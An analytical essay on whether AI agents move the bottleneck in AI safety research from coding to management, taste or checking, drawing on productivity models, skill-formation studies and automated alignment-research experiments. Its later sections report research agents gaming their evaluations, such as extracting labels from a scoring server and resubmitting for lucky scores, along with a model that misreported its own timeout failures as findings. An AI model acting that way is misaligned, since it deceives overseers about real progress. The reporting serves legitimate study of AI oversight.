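Faster coding shortens only the part of a project that consists of coding. Suppose that a project takes one unit of time and coding takes a share p of it. Everything else takes 1 − p. If coding becomes s times faster, it takes p/s, and the whole project takes (1 − p) + p/s. The speed-up of the project is the old time divided by the new:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

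Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the work that doesn't get faster limits how much the whole project can speed up. If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes five times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 of its original time, a speed-up of 1.67 times. The other work takes as long as before, but its share of the project's time rises from 50 per cent to 0.5/0.6, or 83 per cent.

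| Coding becomes | Speed-up if coding was 30% of the project | If it was 50% | If it was 70% | Share of other work in the 50% case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times faster | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.13 | 55% |
| 2 times faster | 1.18 | 1.33 | 1.54 | 67% |
| 5 times faster | 1.32 | 1.67 | 2.27 | 83% |
| 20 times faster | 1.40 | 1.90 | 2.99 | 95% |
| Instant | 1.43 | 2.00 | 3.33 | 100% |

The first row is close to METR's result for returning developers. At that speed, a project would finish only slightly sooner, and teams would not need to reorganise. Once coding is five times faster, speeding it up further saves little time. Going from five to 20 times faster shortens the project that is 50 per cent coding by an eighth, whereas halving the time spent on other work would shorten it by more than 40 per cent.

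The formula can also be used to check reported gains. If a researcher spent half their time coding, even instant coding could only double their output. A fourfold gain requires AI to speed up at least 75 per cent of the work, and a twelvefold gain at least 92 per cent. So if Anthropic's staff are even roughly right, agents must already be doing much of the analysis, writing and planning as well as the coding.

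However, the formula assumes that researchers do the same projects faster. They may change their projects when code takes less time to write, for example by testing ten variations of an experiment instead of two. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the size of this effect from Anthropic's code output. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, instant coding could at most double the number of projects, and so the amount of code. Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much code. Either their projects now contain far more code, or much of the code is of little use.

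In the simplest model, Kwa assumes that the extra code is useful, with diminishing returns. Research output is proportional to code^0.5 × other work^0.5. The exponent 0.5 is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, and is roughly the median of the values people told Kwa were reasonable. Eight times the code with the same other work gives √8, or about 2.83, times the output. If agents speed up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If they also write almost twice as many lines for the same function, it falls to about 2. Kwa's central guess was 2.5, though others at METR disagreed.

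That guess leaves out any help that agents give with the rest of the job. It is also higher than the formula's ceiling of 2, so the ceiling is less firm than it looks. How well extra code can substitute for other work has little effect on the estimate, but a large effect on how researchers now spend their time. If code is a poor substitute, Kwa's model has them spending about 17 per cent of their time coding and most of their time on whatever is holding them back. If it is a good substitute, they spend more than 80 per cent of their time coding. Data on how researchers divide their time would therefore show whether the constraint has moved. METR's survey asked about this, but METR lacked the capacity to analyse the answers.

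### What fills the remaining time

Besides coding, a typical safety project involves choosing a question, designing experiments, waiting for computing power, checking results, writing them up and coordinating with other people. The table divides a hypothetical 20-week project between coding and these other tasks. The numbers are invented, with coding taking half of the time, as in the example above.

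| Task | Weeks before agents | Weeks when coding is 5 times faster | The same, if checking takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Choosing the question | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Designing experiments | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Waiting for computing power | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Checking code and results | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Writing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Coordinating | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 14 |

Coding falls from half of the project to a sixth. Coordination rises from 5 to 8 per cent, but only because the total has shrunk. Halving coordination time would shorten the 12-week project to 11.5 weeks, while halving any of the two-week tasks would shorten it to 11. Coding is therefore no longer the main constraint, but management would become the bottleneck only if coordination took up much more of the project than it does here, or were much harder to speed up than the other tasks.

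The tasks limit output in different ways. A researcher who is waiting for computing power can work on a second project, so waiting delays results without using up labour. Choosing the question takes only one of the 12 weeks, but a bad choice can waste the other 11. If a third of a team's projects lead nowhere and better judgement could prevent all of those failures, the team would produce 50% more useful results without working any faster. The formula leaves out this gain because it counts only time. Research taste could therefore be the scarcest input even though it takes up very little of a researcher's time.

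Checking is the task most likely to grow, because agents produce more to check. In the last column of the table, doubling the checking cuts the project's speed-up from 1.67 to 1.43. There are signs of this growth at Anthropic, where interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee by August 2026 (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). Human attention had become the limit on what the agents could usefully produce. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. They responded by monitoring the agents and building tools that show what the agents are doing.

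The people who use the agents do this managing themselves. Accordingly, Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement over technical expertise and the ability to implement things, Wilmers and colleagues found. An autonomous employee presumably needs less managing. Anthropic also expected human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it, and said people are still better at research taste and judgement.

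AI could automate any of the tasks in the table. Anthropic already has an automated reviewer read every proposed change to its code. In a retrospective test, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site. Agents that run whole research projects would also take over some of the design and writing. Coordination may take less time as well. One engineer told Anthropic in 2025 that what used to take a couple of weeks of building, scheduling meetings and revising could now be done in a couple of hours with colleagues in the room.

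Faster projects could still give managers more to do. Suppose a research manager spends 40 hours on each project, reading the plan, following progress and commenting on the draft. If her team used to finish 12 projects a year and now finishes 20, her work rises from 480 hours a year to 800. If she instead spends an hour a week with each researcher, however many projects they have, her hours stay the same.

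## Whether people with little coding skill can now do the work

Most measurements of speed come from people who could already program, so they can't show whether agents lower the minimum technical skill needed. Nobody appears to have run a trial in which people who write little or no code do AI safety experiments, and the evidence therefore has to come from related work.

### Success by occupation and by expertise

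The largest study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It includes only interactive sessions, in which a person and the agent take turns, and excludes automated pipelines. A Claude model read the transcripts and labelled each session by the kind of work, the user's occupation and expertise, and whether it succeeded.

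Expertise here means how well the user knows the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The model rated it by how precisely users gave instructions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner by this definition. An accountant who has never used Python is an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notice when it gets one wrong.

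The model inferred occupation separately, from clues such as file names and vocabulary, and succeeded in about 70 per cent of sessions. Anthropic instructed it not to treat coding as a sign that the user was a programmer, so a lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in contracts still counts as a lawyer.

A session was a "verified success" if the model both judged that the user had achieved their goal and found hard evidence of it, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's explicit confirmation. A looser measure included partial successes.

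| Users and sessions | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Software occupations, sessions that produced code | 34% | 89% |
| Other occupations, sessions that produced code | 29% | 88% |
| Novices at the task, all sessions | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate to expert users, all sessions | 28–33% | 91–92% |

Expertise in the subject made a large difference to how well sessions went, while occupation made little. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject was almost as good as mastery. When a session ran into trouble, 19 per cent of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent of everyone else. The expertise figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, so experts did not do better merely by choosing easier tasks.

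Anthropic concluded that knowing a subject well matters more than being able to write code. That supports Kidd, but occupation is a poor measure of coding skill, since a biologist who has written analysis scripts for ten years counts as a scientist. People outside software who try Claude Code are probably more technical than their colleagues, and they may attempt easier tasks, which the occupation figures do not seem to adjust for. The model assigned the expertise label from the same transcript it used to judge success, so users whose sessions went smoothly may have looked more expert than they were.

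Managers had the highest rate of verified success of any large occupational group, slightly above software engineers. Anthropic thought that management skills might help people direct an agent, but also that managers may be more likely to say when they got what they asked for, which counts as verification. Even if management skills do help, managers' success with agents wouldn't show that research teams need more managers.

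Coding is harder to separate from the subject in AI safety than in accounting, because the subject is largely machine learning. Where an accountant needs to know the rules, a safety researcher needs to know what a fair experiment looks like, and most researchers learned that while writing machine learning code. Someone from statistics or experimental psychology who understands experiments but programs badly can probably contribute much more with an agent than before. Someone who knows neither programming nor research is a novice in Anthropic's sense and can expect a novice's results. Agents seem to have lowered the minimum coding skill the work requires but left the minimum research skill roughly unchanged.

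### What people learn when AI writes the code

If the work depends on knowledge of the subject, it matters whether people still acquire that knowledge. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 developers who wrote Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They did the study at Anthropic, which had no commercial reason to want the result.

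The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. The second was to write a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Half of the developers, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that saw their code and could write the whole solution if asked. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used, with questions on debugging, reading code and concepts.

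The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance. According to Anthropic's summary, they averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, while the developers who worked by hand averaged 67 per cent. The gap was widest on the debugging questions. The median developer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think fixing those errors taught people how the library works.

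The average times understate how much the AI helped people finish. Everyone in the AI group completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, 90 per cent of the AI group finished both tasks, compared with 60 per cent of the others. Several of those without AI had lost time on basic Python, such as formatting text. In the main trial, Shen and Tamkin gave everyone hints on syntax, and the AI group no longer had a clear speed advantage. The pilot was small, but it is more relevant to Kidd's claim because the AI in that study made up for gaps in basic programming.

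Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| Way of using the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
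| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The developers who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI and were no slower. The two best scorers, like the first group, had the AI write their code, but they then made sure they understood it. These groups were tiny and the developers chose how to work, so the more curious ones may have learned more whatever tool they had.

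The assistant was a chat window running GPT-4o, an old model, so the finding on speed is out of date. The finding on learning may hold up better, since a stronger agent leaves its user fewer errors to fix. But the tasks took less than an hour and the quiz followed immediately, so the trial can't show how much of the gap would remain after months on the job.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports similar evidence from a test with logic puzzles. Participants who asked an AI for help did worse once they no longer had it, although weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) offers a way to reconcile such results with the Claude Code study. Usage records show people applying skills they already have, but reveal little about whether they are forming new ones. A field could therefore seem to have enough capable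 people for some years while it trains fewer of them.

A fellow at a programme like MATS who delegates everything to AI might leave with a paper but be little better at judging the next one. If many fellows did this, it would also prolong the shortage of senior supervisors that MATS's interviewees described, because today's juniors would have to become those supervisors.

### Producing a result and knowing that it is right

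In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) measured what people produced separately from what they understood. They had 54 computer science students build a small web game based on noughts and crosses. One group used an agent that edited their code directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

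Among students who used the chatbot, those who had done well on an earlier web programming quiz produced better games, but among those who used the agent, the weaker programmers' code was as accurate as the stronger programmers'. The agent users understood their own code much less than the chatbot users did, and the weaker programmers among them understood it least. When the students then had to add features without the agent, the agent group did only slightly better than the chatbot group despite starting from better code, and did worse once the analysis adjusted for that difference.

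Agent users who reviewed changes file by file understood more than those who accepted them unread, but still did not reach the chatbot group's average. Only seven students reviewed that carefully, and they also tended to be better programmers. The participants were called "novices" but had about five years of coding experience on average, so a true beginner would probably have understood less.

Anyone can check a game by playing it, but a research result is harder to check because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Suppose a newcomer wants to know whether a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, reveal when it is lying. A common tool for this is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict something from the activations, so the newcomer asks an agent to build one. The agent writes 200 scenarios, half with a lie and half without,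 and makes ten versions of each in different words. It sets aside a random fifth of the 2,000 examples for testing and trains the probe on the rest. The code runs, and the agent reports 97 per cent accuracy with a convincing-looking graph.

The result is worthless because of a data leak, in which information from the test set gets into the training set. Almost every test example has several close paraphrases in the training set, all with the same label, so the probe can score well by recognising the scenario, without detecting anything about lying. If each set of activations contains 4,000 numbers, a probe can memorise the labels of 200 scenarios even if they were assigned at random. Keeping all ten versions of a scenario on the same side of the split fixes the leak and takes a line or two of code. Accuracy might then fall to 55 per cent, barely better than guessing.

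The agent did the programming needed to build the probe, but finding the leak requires hardly any. The newcomer has to think to ask what is in the test set, and it helps to know a standard check, shuffling the labels between scenarios and training again. The probe would then score about 50 per cent on a sound test but still near 97 on the leaky one. Without that knowledge, the newcomer would probably save the code and thank the agent, and Anthropic's classifier could well record a verified success.

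A good agent may find this leak, especially if someone tells it to look, and agents will get better at looking unprompted. But there are always other mistakes to rule out. For example, if the scenarios with lies are longer on average, a probe may be detecting length instead of lying, even when the split is clean.

When the newcomer can't do this checking, someone else has to. Suppose a mentor needs two hours to check each result, and an agent lets the newcomer produce four results a week instead of one. The mentor's checking then rises from two hours a week to eight. A research manager could take over some of this work, but only if they know enough about experiments to ask about the test set. This favours Kidd's "two bullseyes" over the idea that any capable manager from another industry could do the job.

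### What fellowships require in late 2026

Programmes that train safety researchers still want people who can code. In January 2026, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS screened applicants for some projects with coding tests from CodeSignal, which detected AI use. He advised applicants for experimental work to be able to code without AI, "at least for the time being". MATS was considering tests that allow AI, but he said these were harder to design and check. Some mentors already used them, including Neel Nanda, who gave applicants a ten-hour research task and let them use AI however they liked.

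For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS assesses applicants to its empirical track on research taste and technical implementation, with a three-to-five-hour coding assessment. The other six tracks, which include theory, policy and founding organisations, have no central coding test. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* forbids applicants to write any part of an application with a language model unless a test or form allows it. MATS monitors for this and may disqualify applicants. The rule does not specify whether the coding assessment is an exception. MATS also welcomes technical researchers who have no machine learning experience but can show strong reasoning.

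Anthropic's safety fellowship has similar requirements. For the cohorts that began in May and July 2026, Anthropic wanted candidates "fluent in Python programming" and gave them technical assessments. For the January 2027 cohort, USC Viterbi (2026), the University of Southern California's engineering school, told students that the main technical requirement was strong Python and that they needed no doctorate, publications or earlier machine learning experience. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* tells job candidates to complete take-home tests and live interviews without AI unless the company says otherwise. Yet Anthropic has a different fellowship, which sends people to help mission-driven organisations use AI, and its *Prospective Fellows* says applicants may never have written code. Anthropic evidently thinks non-coders can do useful work with AI, but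 it still wants programmers for safety research.

These requirements may be stricter than the work needs. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and it made about 120 offers. With that many applicants, a programme can require coding skill simply because a test is an easy way to shorten the list.

*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of MATS's application data, gives some reason to doubt the value of the CodeSignal coding test. In three cohorts before summer 2026, test scores predicted whom MATS admitted but not how highly mentors later rated them. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, part of the same analysis, reports correlations between scores and ratings of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, in groups of 57 to 71 fellows. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

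However, mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted. Applicants who got in despite a low coding score had presumably impressed someone in another way, which pushes the correlation down. Mentors' ratings are also hard to predict. In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, all the application data together explained 8 to 34 per cent of the variation, depending on the cohort. At most, these figures suggest that extra coding skill made little difference among people who were already good enough to get in. They can't show how people who cannot code would have done.

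MATS had reduced the weight of pure programming by summer 2026. Its composite score for the empirical track was 50 per cent research skills, 35 per cent technical execution and 15 per cent soft skills. Software engineering was under a third of the technical part, or about a tenth of the total score, and machine learning engineering counted for more.

There is still a case for some tests without AI, because two programmers can produce the same work with AI even though one has learned from it and the other has let it replace practice. A fellowship that judged only finished work would find it hard to tell them apart. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Its findings are consistent with AI-free contests making this distinction, since the contests seem to have admitted mainly people who used AI to learn.

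A coding test without AI only indirectly measures the ability to check code. A more direct test would give applicants an agent and a flawed experiment, such as the leaky probe, and ask whether they believe the result. MATS moved toward this kind of test for summer 2026. According to *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, about 394 applicants took an exercise that asked them to evaluate a hypothetical research direction.

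## What is left for people when AI agents run the research

In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments in which agents did safety research from the first idea to the final result. People still had plenty to do, but little of it was management in Kidd's sense.

### Nine agents on one problem

The first experiment dealt with weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a strong one. Researchers use this setup to study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than they are, as they may one day have to. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for training methods that get the most out of the strong model when its only teacher is the weak one. On the main task, the weak and strong models judged which of two chatbot answers was better.

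The measure of success was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model could reach 80 per cent, a student that reaches 70 per cent has closed half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

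Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel. Each had its own workspace and could share findings on a forum, access the others' code, and submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR. People gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. After that, the agents chose their own hypotheses and experiments.

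Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 hours of agent work and cost about $18,000, including computing power. Anthropic paid human researchers $150 an hour in its second experiment. At that rate, the two researchers' combined 14 days of work, at eight hours a day, would cost $16,800, roughly the same as the agents.

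The comparison favored the agents, though. The researchers only tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones, started with the researchers' code and worked about seven times as many hours. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test.

The agents' methods only partly carried over to other settings. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on a maths task and 0.47 on a coding task. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths and made coding performance worse. Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems it uses to train its commercial models, and the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had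 scored 0.78. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

The agents also cheated. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and picked that answer. Others worked out the correct labels from the server by changing their prediction for a single example and checking whether the PGR went up. Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks, and when the team blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic caught the cheating on maths and coding and disqualified those entries.

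### Agents against 28 researchers

The second experiment, from August 2026, used a better human comparison. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and used the score to choose what to try next.

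Each method was scored on how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour it closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks. The average was a geometric mean, so a method had to improve results on every benchmark to score above zero. It also had to leave the model's general abilities intact. The share of the gap closed by the agents' best methods ranged from 26 per cent for flattery to 96 per cent for reward hacking. For all ten problems, behaviour also improved on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

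The human ideas came from 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had each published on at least one of the problems. They had up to eight hours to write down an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Here too the agents had an advantage, because the researchers couldn't test their ideas and improve them. On three of the seven problems, every human idea either damaged the model's general abilities or scored zero. A researcher who saw that result would normally revise the idea and try again. The agents' result is also exaggerated because it is the best of about 150 noisy measurements. If 150 methods were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of three points, the top scorer would look about eight points better than it was.

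Some people had much better ideas than others. On deception, Anthropic reports that six human ideas closed 20 per cent of the gap on average, compared with 85 per cent for the agents. Yet the agents' best method, from more than 150 attempts, was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, which was a single untested idea.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when a person sets the direction. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups scored about the same. This is the best evidence against the view that research taste is the scarce input, but it has two weaknesses. The agents could drop the human idea if something else worked better, so both groups may have ended up pursuing similar ideas. All the agents had also read the same survey of published work. On flattery, 98 per cent of the agents'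 methods followed a technique from a 2023 paper. In a single trial without the survey, the share of the gap closed fell from 29 to 21 per cent. The agents may not need advice from a living researcher because the survey lets them use the taste of earlier ones.

In the last test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This was much better than the April result on a commercial model. But the agent was optimising its score on the same kind of automated audit that produced these figures, and the audit covered only the ten problems.

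### The work that people kept

People handed over some of their work in the four months between the two experiments. The last column of the table gives the closest matching role in Kidd's argument.

| Work | April 2026 | August 2026 | Nearest role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People | People | Connector or senior researcher |
| Deciding how to measure success | People | People | Senior researcher or Iterator |
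| Setting starting directions | People | Agents, with no measurable loss | Mentor |
| Proposing methods and running experiments | Agents | Agents | Iterator |
| Sharing findings within the team | Agents, through a forum | Agents, through a forum | Research manager |
| Looking for cheating | People | A Claude model | Senior researcher |
| Arranging tests in new settings | People | People | Iterator |

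Deciding how to measure success took a lot of effort. For the coding task in April, the team balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, so that a model could not guess the label from the difficulty alone. They also collected solutions from many language models, because a single model's style might reveal the label. The agents got around this by sorting the solutions by which model had probably written them.

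Wen and colleagues concluded that the key bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. They spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent devising those methods themselves. The remaining work was technical, and researchers did it, but not all of them were senior. Chen, the first author of the August study, was in Anthropic's fellowship programme, so a relatively junior person with good supervision can do some of this work.

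### Epoch AI's test of its own work

Both experiments gave the agents a number to improve, which most research doesn't have. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own everyday work, where a person has to decide whether the result is good enough.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round as 11 tasks for six models, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch marked the output against a list of what it expects from its employees, and a score of 100 per cent would mean it could safely automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

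The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that needed judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a text limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their work, and 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. As with the leaky probe, the conclusion was wrong even though the code had run properly.

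Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) again graded the work by hand. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to check research.

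Most of Epoch's work is not alignment research, and the test covers only a few tasks. Work that scores 82 per cent can also still save a lot of time if a person can fix the rest quickly. But the person has to find the mistakes first, and the list of expectations doesn't show which mistakes are hard to find. Models can also reach the standard. Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

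### Taste and checking as the scarce inputs

Together, these results support a rival to Kidd's forecast. If agents can test 150 methods in two days, a team's output depends on whether it can choose a question worth answering and tell a real result from a false one. Both skills require research experience, so hiring more research managers to keep projects on schedule wouldn't supply them. On this view, the scarce people are Connectors and senior researchers, the group that most of MATS's technical interviewees also expected to become more valuable.

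The evidence is stronger for some parts of research taste than for others. Choosing a method seems to be getting easier, at least when there is a good score to optimize. Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas may make up for a lack of taste, since agents can try things that an experienced researcher would dismiss. In April, nine agents with no assigned directions soon converged on similar ideas but still scored almost three times the human baseline.

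Agents can't choose a research question by trying out 150 and seeing which one scores best. Chen and colleagues point out that some dangerous behaviour has no benchmark because it is new or was too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Somebody has to suspect that such a problem exists and work out how to observe it, which is close to a Connector's job.

Checking may be the last task that people can safely hand over to AI. In the August study, a Claude model approved the code before each run, and a later search of the records found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent tried to resubmit the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and none produced a winning method. This suggests that AI can do much of the routine checking. But Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a clean report from a model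 is weak evidence that the same model can be trusted.

A weakness of this rival view is that it assumes each senior researcher can use the agents' output without much help. That seems to have been true in these experiments, where small teams worked on one problem at a time. An organisation with 40 researchers, each running agents on a different problem, would have to decide who gets the computing power, notice when two people are doing the same work and train junior researchers to check results. None of the experiments tested that situation, which is where Kidd expects Amplifiers to matter most.

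### Whether directing agents is management

Kidd could reply that the people in these experiments were managers. They set a goal, divided the work among nine agents, read the reports and dealt with misconduct. Some of their findings sound like advice to a new manager. Agents explored more when they had different starting points, and a fixed workflow of proposing an idea, planning, coding and testing made the results worse. Agents with more freedom ran a small experiment first and committed to a larger one only if the small one worked.

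The reply is fair about delegation. Someone who can't explain what a good result looks like will do badly with agents, just as they would with junior staff. But the reply stretches the word "management" to cover everything else the team did. Balancing a dataset and hiding the test labels are technical jobs. So is noticing that an agent has been changing one prediction at a time to get the labels from a server. An excellent manager who had never run a machine learning experiment would probably have mistaken that for real progress.

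Much of what managers do for people was also unnecessary. Nobody had to recruit the agents, resolve conflicts between them or give them career advice. The agents shared findings through a software forum that needed no coordinator. This sharing mattered, since removing the forum in a single trial cut the proportion of the gap closed from 23 to 17 per cent.

Counting everyone who directs agents as a manager would also make management the bottleneck more or less by definition, because almost every researcher will soon direct agents. Kidd's forecast is about Amplifiers, so it requires the narrower meaning of "management".

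### Computing power

The bottleneck may be the time and compute that experiments need, rather than people. Chen and colleagues could test many ideas because each took only 30 minutes on one GPU. They expect that more serious failures may appear only when agents work for days, and that researchers will need many long runs to observe them reliably. Safety research would then progress more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

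As a rough estimate, testing 150 methods for half an hour each would take 75 GPU-hours and cost $225 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. If each test took three days, the search would take 10,800 GPU-hours and cost $32,400. Ten such searches would cost $324,000, about as much as two research managers at MATS's advertised salaries. These figures assume one GPU per test, but large models need many at once, so the real cost could be far higher.

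Anthropic could easily afford this. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A nonprofit with 15 staff might have to choose between paying for experiments and paying for managers. But a shortage of computing power would make research taste more valuable, because a team that can run only five long experiments needs somebody who can choose them well.

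More computing power doesn't always help either. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, but their best attempt achieved only 15 per cent of the technique's gains. This looks very different from Anthropic's results, partly because the agents were compared with stronger human work. Owen and Bye chose a technique already known to work, whereas Anthropic's agents were compared with a week of human tuning and with untested ideas.

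### How long people will be the bottleneck

All these arguments may apply only for a short period. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario AI 2027, tries to predict when AI will replace human researchers. Its milestone is the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, which roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

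Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect this to happen in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks, which would include management, before 2028. Kidd's forecast for Amplifiers also covers 2027. If both forecasts are right, the shortage of managers will be at its worst just as the leading companies stop needing human researchers.

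The forecast depends heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues use it to calculate that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this happening by November below 4 per cent, even with their most aggressive model. Their methods now give dates for the milestone ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, although they doubt that these would change the main conclusions.

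Their forecasts have moved a lot this year. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, then changed them sharply in response to a single report from METR. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the group's earlier scenario. They raised that figure to about 75 per cent in July.

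Epoch's researchers are more cautious. Owen and Bye conclude that agents can't yet carry an original research project from start to finish. Their colleague Anson Ho had earlier tried to automate his own job and failed on every task, but even he expected that to change by the end of the decade, which is only a few years away. Tests may also become a less useful guide to what agents can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

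Safety research might need people for longer than the forecast implies. The milestone concerns companies trying to build better AI, and they can usually tell whether they have succeeded. It is often much harder to tell whether a safety method works. Small organisations will also get the best systems later than the companies that build them. But a company in a hurry could hand its safety research to AI before anyone knows whether that is wise.

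A short period is a problem for someone who still needs the years of experience that MATS asks of its research managers. The table shows how many months of useful work a person who starts preparing in January 2027 can do before AI takes over the job.

| Preparation needed | AI takes over at the end of 2027 | At the end of 2029 | At the end of 2032 | Average if all three are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
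| 3 months | 9 | 33 | 69 | 37 |
| 1 year | 0 | 24 | 60 | 28 |
| 3 years | 0 | 0 | 36 | 12 |

The person who needs three years contributes only if AI takes over late. The table understates the contribution of people who learn on the job, because they do some useful work from the beginning. But the person who needs three months contributes about three times as much on average, and is the only one of the three who helps at all if the AI Futures Project is right.

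Research taste probably takes at least as long to develop, so a beginner can't avoid the problem by training as a Connector instead. Employers who believe the short forecasts should look for people who are nearly ready, such as an experienced research manager from a drug company who needs a few months to learn the field, or a safety researcher who has already supervised juniors.

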